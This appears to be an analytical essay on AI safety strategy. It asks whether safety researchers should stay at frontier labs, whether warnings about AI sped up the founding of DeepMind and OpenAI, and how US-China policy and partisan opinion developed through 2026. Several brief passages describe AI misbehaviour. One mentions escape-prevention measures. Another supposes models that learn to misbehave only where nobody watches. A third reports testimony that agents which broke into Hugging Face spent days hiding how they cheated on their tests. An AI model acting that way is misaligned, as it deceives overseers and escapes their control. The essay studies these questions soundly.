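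A small safety team inside an AI company could gather concrete evidence of danger to persuade colleagues, install measures that make it harder for an AI system to escape, or do research towards a model that people could safely trust with later decisions. The team would have very little influence, so its measures could use only a small share of the company's computing power, perhaps 3%, and managers would remove any that slowed other teams down. The company would keep the team only as long as that was less trouble than sacking its members. The far more numerous researchers outside the company could help by developing methods the team could use.

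Several people with experience of the field thought this was too hopeful. One, drawing on his time at Google, said that almost every useful safety measure disrupts someone's work, if only because the safety team has to pester other people for information. He made an exception for checking records of how the company uses its own AI systems after the fact, which need not hold anyone up. He also thought 3% of the computing power was far too much to expect. Ten people out of 1,000 might expect 1%, but he guessed they would get 0.3% because managers would value their work less than other teams' work. He thought they could still do useful research with that. Others expected the company to wall off its projects from each other, or to decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and so stop hiring them.

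The critic who drew on his time at Google also thought that ten well-chosen people might achieve something, but that ten randomly chosen safety researchers probably wouldn't. Someone defending the scenario conceded that some of the ten would need drive and political skill that few safety researchers have. The argument for staying therefore depends partly on who stays, and a brilliant researcher without those traits may be among those with the least to lose by leaving.

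Asked whether fewer safety staff should quit, Shlegeris said he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He didn't apply this to Anthropic, because so many people there would try to put reasonable safety measures in place that one more adds much less. The invented lab might hardly be affected by going from 200 worried researchers to 155, but a lab that went from ten to five could lose the only people able to run its monitoring. An appeal for everyone to quit would therefore do the most harm at companies with few safety staff, which are also the ones where critics are angriest.

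Shlegeris also said that most of the people he knew who had left over their company's lack of caution did so less in protest than because they found the place unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. Others in the discussion counted about six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. One person who had left said that the untrustworthiness of OpenAI's leadership was a significant factor in the decision, but its safety policies were not. Urging people like these to stay for the good of the world means asking them to work for bosses they don't trust, and some would do poor work if they stayed.

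### The advice from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours sums up its recommendation on lab jobs as "it's complicated". It recommends considering roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as safety research, work on model release policies, and security against model theft. It tells readers to avoid most other roles, including sales, marketing, human resources and research that makes models more powerful, unless they feel "awesome" about the company's leadership as a force for good. This advice is stricter than its job board was when Ellen complained about it, but more lenient than that of Rogero, who wants his readers to refuse all of these jobs.

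80,000 Hours says that influencing a lab's culture or decisions from within probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there, though it can be a bonus. It warns that raising a concern often makes no difference, and that arguing badly may convince colleagues that the case for caution is weak. It also expects criticism to count for more when it comes from someone who does their main job well. This gives capabilities researchers who are worried about AI an incentive to advance it so that colleagues will take their arguments for slowing it down seriously.

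Some of 80,000 Hours' advice is meant to stop employees from staying too long. It suggests they have friends whose income doesn't depend on the company, notice if their role drifts towards something harmful, and keep enough savings to quit. It has heard of labs suggesting other roles to people who applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risk. It also mentions an anonymous adviser's argument that one more capabilities researcher barely matters, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021. But a frontier lab's new hire probably contributes more than the average conference author, given how much labs pay to recruit them. 80,000 Hours has a different concern, that people can use this kind of argument to justify unethical actions, but it doesn't rule the argument out.

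80,000 Hours' largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The article discloses this in a note. These ties don't make the advice wrong, and the article devotes a good deal of space to the general case against working at frontier labs, but anyone using it to decide whether to join Anthropic might also want to hear from someone without such ties.

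80,000 Hours' newer page for people already inside the labs, *What should you do next?*, is more urgent. It tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its three examples come from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led governance work there, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Kokotajlo went on to found the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. Two of the three examples are about people who left, so the page is hardly an argument for staying. It advises lab staff to use their positions while they still have influence, which for some people will mean moving to a better position.

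### Bringing researchers round

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to how people might deliver the message. Suppose someone tells a capabilities researcher that they are hastening the apocalypse and should join the other side, and the researcher asks to be left alone. When someone else later offers a better argument, the researcher assumes it is the same one and ignores it, so the first conversation has done more harm than saying nothing. Byrnes wanted safety people to treat these researchers as future allies, find out what they already believe and teach from there.

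He made an exception for people who already think advanced AI will end badly, with whom one can be more direct. He thought this explained why the LessWrong plan's author had got on well when he tried it on a chat server run by EleutherAI, an open-source research group whose members often took alignment seriously. Another reader warned that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share those beliefs and would resent being told that they were speeding up everyone's death. The plan's author agreed to tailor his approach. Someone else replied that people only get really angry at a strange idea if they suspect it is true, so anger might be a good sign. Even if it is, the conversation does no good if the researcher angrily avoids the subject from then on.

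Byrnes had a broader version of this worry. In a passage that Grace quotes, he predicted that an attempt to slow research through regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". That prediction looks less convincing now. After three years of open letters, protests and calls for a ban, more than 1,100 lab employees signed the July 2026 statement on a slowdown, so public campaigning evidently didn't turn all researchers against the idea. The statement is weaker evidence about Byrnes's narrower claim, because we don't know how many of the signatories, or of the far more numerous colleagues who didn't sign, had ever been personally attacked.

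Researchers were not very receptive to begin with. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". *I Would Have Solved Alignment* blames some of the distance on safety people's own caution. It argues that they had become so afraid of speeding up AI that they hesitated even to publish alignment research, which cut them off from the wider field and slowed AI only slightly. Researchers who never meet anyone working on safety are also more likely to get their first impression of it from an insult.

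One person who had long opposed calls for a ban explained why he wanted to keep the industry friendly. Limiting fossil fuels is hard enough, he wrote, when nearly every climate scientist agrees about the danger. It would be harder still if climatology didn't exist and the only recognised experts on the climate were petroleum engineers and oil executives. He thought AI was in that position, so it was vital to convince the industry's own researchers and not to antagonise them. He later changed his mind, partly because his median estimate for the arrival of AGI had moved from around 2040 to around 2030. That cut the time he expected to have from about eighteen years to about eight, which makes patient persuasion a much weaker plan.

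Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, made the largest attempt at such conversations, interviewing 97 AI researchers in early 2022. Most were authors from two big machine learning conferences. Gates asked what they expected from AI, presented the main arguments for alignment risk and listened to their objections. In a follow-up five to six months later, 51% reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a lot for one conversation, compared with the tiny shifts from doorstep canvassing that the head of CeSIA cited. But participants were describing their own beliefs to a project they had already chosen to help, and a lasting effect on beliefs needn't change someone's work. The interviews show that a friendly approach can hold researchers' attention, but since no group got a hostile version of the same conversation, they don't show that a blunt approach would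 have lost it.

Persuasion of this kind could also aim to move capabilities researchers into safety work without their leaving their employer. Grace thought many people were already convinced intellectually but had not acted on it, and that it wouldn't be hard to help them organise. Suppose the 50 researchers in the example move to the lab's safety team and the lab replaces them in their old jobs. Capabilities output falls by as much as if they had quit, but the lab, now with 1,050 researchers, still has 205 who are worried, or 19.5%. It also pays for 50 more people to work on safety. In theory, this is better than either quitting or staying in their old jobs, provided the lab agrees to pay and the safety work doesn't turn out to be capabilities work.

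## Does warning about powerful AI speed up the race to build it?

People who warn about advanced AI claim both that it will be very powerful and that building it could end in disaster. Someone who believes only the first claim has a reason to build it before anyone else does. Tamsin Leake, who supports a pause, thinks this has already happened once. In Leake's view, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom began warning about AI, many listeners concluded that nobody should build it, but a few decided they had better be first, and they started the present race. Leake doesn't think the early warnings did more harm than silence, since they also produced the field of alignment research. Leake's new worry is that warning politicians would lead some governments to hold back and others to race, and a government can do far more damage than a start-up. Leake put the odds that pause advocacy does more good than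 harm at about 50:50.

Before the AI race began, Bostrom (2011) pointed out in *Information Hazards* that drawing attention to an idea can be dangerous even when the idea is already public, which he called an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and experts who discuss one at length draw his attention to it. Bostrom also noted that clumsy secrecy often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start work on a bomb.

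Bostrom's adversary wants to cause harm, but most people racing to build AI don't, so they may respond to an argument that the race endangers them too. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) explains why that argument often doesn't get through. Suppose you want a friend to worry about AI. You first argue that AI could soon be enormously powerful, since otherwise the danger won't interest them. The power is easier to understand than the danger, so the friend accepts that part and rushes to help people or countries they like build powerful AI first. Karnofsky says he has seen this happen in several significant cases but gives no examples. On his blog, Cold Takes, he calls this way of thinking the competition frame, in which what matters is who gets there first, as opposed to the caution frame, in which everyone can lose together. National security officials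 worried him most, because he thinks they are used to asking how to stay ahead of other countries.

Karnofsky advised against saying only that powerful AI is important and may come soon, or that AI is dangerous in some vague way. People tend to hear "dangerous" as "powerful", and those who never learned why AI might be dangerous may relax too early. For example, developers might train a system until its visible misbehaviour stops, when it has only learned to misbehave where nobody can see. He preferred explaining how a misaligned AI could turn on everyone, including whoever built it, because that gives even a selfish listener a reason to slow down. He didn't recommend silence, because he thought that without any warnings the world might have had more time but almost nobody preparing for the danger, which would have been worse.

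### The letter to Roosevelt

People who fear this effect often think of the atomic bomb. On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Six years later, the United States had atomic bombs and Germany had surrendered without building one.

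Einstein and Szilard's letter to Roosevelt is a poor example of a warning that backfired, because they weren't asking the government to hold back. They wanted it to secure uranium ore, keep in touch with the physicists and help speed up their experiments. The letter shows that scientists can get a government interested in a weapon when they try to, but not how a government responds when they ask it not to build one.

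The letter may not have sped things up much either. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, which met that October and approved $6,000 for experiments. The full-scale American programme came about two years later, after British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible. Their work grew out of a 1940 calculation by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, which was independent of the letter. Germany had organised its own uranium research in April 1939, before Einstein signed the letter. Without the letter, the United States would probably still have built the bomb, though perhaps later. But the $6,000 did buy materials for the research that led to the first reactor, and later reactors made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. The war ended within weeks of the first test, so a delay of even a few months might have meant nobody used the bomb in that war.

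Einstein's regret is more relevant to AI than his letter is. He said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb. He had acted on a mistaken belief about Germany that was hard to correct in 1939 because the country was secretive and hostile. Bostrom points out that a country far ahead in conventional weapons can end up worse off by rushing to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could, because the secret will leak and the enemies will then have bombs too.

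### How DeepMind found its money

The early history of the labs fits Leake's account better, although much of what sped them up was not a warning. DeepMind's founders started the company in 2010, when few investors took general AI seriously. That summer two of them, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the future of AI. The organisation that later became MIRI ran it, and the investor Peter Thiel supported it. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of the founders and helping to connect them with Thiel. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, also says that Yudkowsky helped introduce them to their first funder.

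Yudkowsky was warning about AI by then, but he helped DeepMind by making an introduction. He could do so because he had spent years among people who were excited about superintelligence, and he had once hoped to bring it about himself. The conference served enthusiasts as well as people worried about AI. If the field had said less about the danger but still held the conference, it might have helped DeepMind just as much.

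According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of a biography of Hassabis, Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and he had stopped investing by late 2012 because AI had become too expensive and mainstream. More publicity in 2010 might therefore have put him off, though it might also have attracted other investors.

If Thiel had said no, DeepMind might have started later or not at all. But AI progress didn't depend on DeepMind alone. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network, so convincingly that large companies began competing to hire such researchers. The Singularity Summit played no part in their work. So the introduction probably led to a company that openly aimed at general AI being founded earlier, but it probably did less to speed up the underlying technology.

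### How fear helped to start OpenAI

Fear of AI played a more direct part in the founding of OpenAI. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 was meant to get two hostile groups to talk. One was researchers who hoped to build advanced AI, including Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, and the other was people who feared it, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Elon Musk. The podcast episode *EP 7* places the conference between Google's purchase of DeepMind and the start of OpenAI. By the end of the year, Musk and Sutskever had joined Sam Altman in founding OpenAI.

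In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he told Musk in an email, which came out years later in their lawsuit, that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI from being developed. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Hagey says Altman's conversations with Thiel about DeepMind's progress also influenced him.

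Altman's decision differs from the mistake that Karnofsky describes, because Altman had heard about the danger and repeated it in public. He joined the race because he thought it was unstoppable and trusted himself more than Google. Several of his colleagues later came to trust themselves more than OpenAI, and left to found Anthropic. A clearer explanation of misalignment wouldn't have changed either decision, because they already knew the explanation. To change their minds, someone would have had to convince them that other companies could be stopped, or that they themselves were no safer than their rivals.

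In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", in a post reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). His reasons were that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman is a good witness on the decision to start OpenAI, since he helped make it, and Hagey's account supports the claim about DeepMind. That Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is only Altman's opinion. It also suited Altman to say so, because Yudkowsky had recently been accusing people like him of endangering everyone, and the post made Yudkowsky jointly responsible.

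Yudkowsky has said that the launch of OpenAI "trashed humanity's chances of survival". Others are less sure that the early warnings made things worse. One forum commenter had expected general AI to come from the finance industry or an indifferent technology giant, and thought it clearly better that DeepMind and OpenAI led the field instead. But the commenter's list of indifferent giants included Google, which has owned DeepMind since 2014, and Microsoft, which became OpenAI's main backer.

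Somebody would still have built large language models without OpenAI, since Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind them, in 2017. Google also had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out, but kept it from the public. ChatGPT's release attracted money and rivals sooner than Google seemed likely to, perhaps by a year or two, though nobody can measure this. If safety researchers could have used that time, losing it was a real harm of the early warnings. The harm was smaller if, as Karnofsky supposes, there would have been hardly any safety researchers to use it.

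### Has everyone already heard?

A warning can only alert people who don't yet know that AI is powerful. In 2010 that was nearly everyone. By 2026, technology companies were spending so heavily on AI infrastructure that few investors needed campaigners to point out the opportunity. A commenter replying to Leake made this argument when the sums were much smaller, saying that the existing companies already had enough money and talent to end the world. The commenter added that governments joining the race might slow it by dividing up the researchers and chips, and that the chance of a treaty outweighed any risk.

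Leake answered that attention comes in degrees. It could still rise, and a treaty might delay dangerous AI by only a few years, so the size of each effect matters. In an invented example, a campaign raises the chance of a treaty by 5 percentage points, and the treaty would delay dangerous AI by four years. The average delay is 2.4 months (0.05 × 48). The campaign also raises the chance that a government starts a crash programme by 20 points, and the programme would bring dangerous AI forward by 18 months. On average, that brings it forward by 3.6 months, so the campaign makes dangerous AI arrive 1.2 months sooner overall. If officials already know how powerful AI is, the campaign might raise the chance of a crash programme by only 5 points, which brings dangerous AI forward by 0.9 months on average. The net effect is then a delay of 1.5 months.

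The second result holds only if officials have heard about the power of AI but haven't made up their minds about the danger. That seems roughly true today. Companies advertise what their models can do, and few explain how a misaligned model could escape control. So a campaigner who focuses on loss of control now adds little to the excitement and may still change someone's mind about the danger. The same message was riskier in 2010, when the campaigner had to persuade people of both the power and the danger.

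The saturation argument has two gaps. The first is that many politicians have heard little about AI, as García Martínez found in the British parliaments. But most governments lack the chips and money to compete at the frontier, so alerting them is less dangerous than alerting the United States or China, and their support could help bring about a treaty. The larger gap is escalation. The American and Chinese governments already know that AI matters, but either could still decide to run a secret military programme or treat the other's progress as an emergency. Splitting researchers between more projects might slow the leader for a while, but it would also create more competitors, and a government can bring new money rather than divide existing funds.

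Another commenter suggested explaining to officials that a destructive weapon isn't necessarily a deterrent. Nuclear weapons can deter attacks, but an engineered pandemic can't protect the country that releases it, and superintelligence that nobody can control may be more like a pandemic. This is close to Karnofsky's advice about a danger that also threatens the builder, put in military terms. The argument works only if officials doubt that they could control the system, and they may prefer to believe the people offering to build it.

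Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that armed forces are already adopting AI too quickly. They say AI companies and safety organisations use talk of an arms race and existential risk to justify putting AI into military systems without the testing that other dangerous technologies need. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped develop ways of measuring nuclear risk while the United States really was in an arms race. Starr thought engineers should calculate the risks and society should decide which to accept.

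The paper's complaint is fair when a lab warns that AI is dangerous and then offers it to the military so that democracies can keep the lead. It doesn't fit campaigners who want to halt development altogether, though the paper tends to treat them and such labs as allies. Armies would probably have bought AI anyway, because they think it is useful.

### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, lab chiefs, lab staff and campaigners all warned the US government within a few months, so its response is a useful test of Leake's fear. President Trump refused to slow down, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 29 September he signed The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order telling federal agencies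 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would also consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups.

The White House seems to have heard only part of the campaigners' warning when it chose the new name. Campaigners use "superintelligence" for something that might kill everyone, but the White House chose it to capture the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The order puts no duties on companies and has no penalties, but it gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, according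 to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). If Congress ever applied the word to all AI, including chatbots, campaigners for a ban on superintelligence would need another name for what they want to ban.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to Karnofsky's competition frame in November, when he treated the danger of AI as a reason to stay ahead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Even a country that wants to stay ahead needn't go as fast as it can. Bostrom suggests that a leader who wants to keep its lead for as long as possible might push the frontier as slowly as an acceptable lead allows.

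But the warnings of 2026 didn't create this policy. Trump's government had published an AI plan subtitled "Winning the Race" in July 2025, a year before the break-in, and he had already repealed Biden's order on AI safety. He also called warnings of catastrophe a hoax, so he can hardly have been acting on them. If warnings had sped the government up, we might see something new, such as a state programme to build superintelligence, but none of the measures described here created one. Trump didn't slow down in response to the warnings, but that isn't evidence that they sped him up.

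Trump also took some mildly cautious steps. On the same day as the order about names, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised controls to monitor their models and stop them from hacking, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee to oversee the team. No law enforces these promises, and Trump called the arrangement self-policing. The accord doesn't require any company to train more slowly. It would matter if an auditor found a serious problem and a company held back a model as a result.

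The agreement with China fits the cooperation story better. At a September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The two official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), say almost the same thing, except that the Chinese statement still calls the technology AI.

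A channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington would need a way to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, made a similar case for the channel days before the leaders met again. It also quotes an investor who asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. An official could want such a channel without believing that AI might cause extinction, so the Hugging Face break-in may explain the channel better than years of advocacy do.

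By November the two governments were both cooperating and competing. On 10 November Bessent said he expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. If these limits hold China back, American labs could be more careful without losing their lead, though Bessent's remarks don't suggest that this is the plan. China might also respond by building its own chips faster. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it wanted its own, but that it was probably many years behind.

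On 19 November Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also said that "we have to be very careful" in managing its bad elements, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Later that day Xi Jinping told him that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Global Times is a state newspaper, and a country that is behind in AI has an interest in asking the one ahead to be careful. Still, Xi's repeated public calls for safety cooperation are hard to reconcile with the prediction that talk of danger would only make China race harder.

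The most definite result was about weapons. According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. This partly addresses the worry that armies will adopt AI too quickly, but it sets no standard for testing military AI, and Bessent described no way to check compliance. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on guardrails. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

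Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thinks Trump felt free to hold these talks because he was confident the United States was ahead. If so, the same competitive attitude that makes him refuse a slowdown also made him willing to talk, and he may lose interest if China catches up. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In the calculation about pause advocacy, the benefit came entirely from a treaty. If the campaign raised the chance of a treaty by only 1 percentage point instead of 5, it would gain about half a month, less than the 0.9 months it would still lose.

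The voluntary accord has moved faster than the diplomacy. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that in early December the companies met officials from the Super Intelligence Force and promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They want the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, one day before the force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due.

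## Does advocacy split the parties and provoke organised opposition?

Most policy questions never become partisan. A few agencies, committees and interest groups treat them as technical matters and adjust the rules a little at a time. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) describes how this can change suddenly when a disaster, a scandal or a social movement draws in politicians and voters who had paid no attention before. Large policy changes become possible within months, and sometimes the issue then becomes a matter of party loyalty.

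Gun control came to divide the American parties. Politicians once treated it mainly as a matter of crime and public safety, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) mostly concerned itself with hunting, conservation and marksmanship. In 1977, members who cared more about the right to own guns took over the NRA's convention in Cincinnati. The parties moved apart over the following decades. Many Republican states now let people carry a hidden gun without a permit, while many Democratic states let courts take guns from people who seem dangerous. Congress was mostly deadlocked. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Connecticut, a bill to extend background checks failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed, even though polls put public support at around 90%.

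So politicisation brought quick change where one party held power, but very little where a law needed support from both. The 2013 gun bill failed partly because its opponents were more likely than its supporters to vote on the issue, and support for regulating AI also looks broad but not very intense. Even so, most people in both parties still want to keep guns from anyone under a domestic-violence restraining order. Advocates might therefore still get a divided Congress to require companies to report AI accidents, but politicisation is a greater risk to a treaty that has to last through several presidencies.

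It is hard to say who started the conflict over guns. The NRA revolt came nine years after a major federal gun law, perhaps because of it. But the parties were also dividing along urban and rural lines, which would have drawn gun owners towards the Republicans anyway. Causes are similarly hard to separate for AI, because warnings, a new president, lost jobs and data centres all arrived within a few years.

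### The parties have changed places

Pew Research Center asks Americans every year how they feel about AI in daily life. Overall concern has changed little since 2023, but the results look very different when split by party. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, with independents counted under the party they lean towards.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
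| 2021 | 45 | 31 | Republicans +14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | Republicans +14 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | Republicans +13 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | Republicans +9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | Democrats +1 |
| 2026 (June) | 49 | 56 | Democrats +7 |

The gap between the parties on this question was half as large in 2026 as in 2021, when hardly anyone campaigned about AI. But opinion has since shifted among the groups a politicisation theory would predict. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties have hardly changed. Committed partisans tend to follow their leaders, and Trump has made winning the AI race a Republican aim.

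Trump can't be the whole explanation, because Republican concern had already fallen by four points in 2024, before he returned to office. Warnings about extinction fit the dates even less well, because the pause letter and the extinction statement both came out in 2023, when Republicans were the more worried party. The June 2026 survey came before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't have affected its results. Worry about jobs fits better, since the share of Democrats who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share went from 70% to 68%. Neither the question about jobs nor the one about concern mentions catastrophe, so a Democrat who dislikes Trump's friends in the technology industry could give the worried answer to both without having heard of alignment.

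A September 2026 AP-NORC poll, reported by the Los Angeles Times, asked about matters closer to AI safety. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing "too fast", against about half of Republicans. But most Democrats and most Republicans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The public doesn't yet seem to see either party as clearly better on AI. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle it, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better at it.

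A Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters in May found a similar pattern. When asked whether regulation should prioritise protecting the public interest or promoting innovation, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the public interest. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Polls like these probably overstate how far the parties agree on what to do, because few people will say they favour AI beyond human control or oppose the public interest. The parties' supporters disagreed on the question about other countries, which offered two respectable answers and matters most to anyone who wants a worldwide halt.

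### What senators agreed on

The most lopsided vote on AI came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The vote showed that a coalition from both parties could defeat something the AI industry badly wanted. But the margin makes the Senate look more united than it was, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was going to lose. Senators also had many reasons to oppose it, including children's safety, musicians' rights and the powers of the states, so the vote didn't show that all 99 were worried about catastrophe.

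It did not settle the matter. By November, Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes how Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The lawsuits may have frightened Colorado's legislators, but the governor, Jared Polis, had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, so Colorado might have weakened it anyway.

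On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Three of its five witnesses came from the AI safety field: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Daniel Kokotajlo. Painter testified that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had spent days hiding how they cheated on their tests (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senators had people to ask about the break-in because the field had worked on such problems for years.

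The observer quoted by thezvi, who found the hearing extremely bipartisan, thought every senator there wanted tougher liability for developers and new laws, and wanted them soon. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes more disagreement. The chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, wanted to make companies pay for damage their agents do, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party. Most of the other Republicans stressed competition with China, while Democrats asked for mandatory safety standards. Liu reports that Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried about China and feared falling behind if the United States slowed down alone. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which censors the internet, would let rogue agents run loose.

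Hawley supports regulating AI, but not because of the extinction argument. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity and complained about "all of this talk about the end of the world". He also opposed letting AI companies write the rules or exempting them from antitrust law. He sees an AI agent as a product and thinks whoever makes a reckless product should pay for the harm. A conservative can hold that view without agreeing with MIRI. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

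Democrats and Republicans continued to cooperate on narrower problems. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House calling for better defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and security standards for AI agents, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by two Democrats and one Republican. Joining a caucus is a small commitment, but Republicans probably wouldn't have joined one with "AI Safety" in its name if they already associated the phrase with Democrats.

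### How the opposition grew

SB 1047, the California bill that Soares thought too timid, started the first big fight between the safety field and the AI industry. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm co-sponsored it. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100m to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued developers whose negligence led to a disaster. The state senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

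Opposition to the bill organised over the summer and included Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Critics said it would drive start-ups out of California, and that nobody would publish a model openly if they might be liable for what strangers did with it. Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that a rule for the most expensive models would miss dangerous smaller ones.

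The fight over SB 1047 is the clearest case of safety advocacy provoking organised opposition, since the campaign against the bill was a direct response to it. But it didn't split the parties. Most of the prominent people on both sides were Democrats, and the main dispute was between safety groups and technology companies. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The earlier fight may have made the milder bill look reasonable, or it may have delayed legislation by a year and left California with a weaker law.

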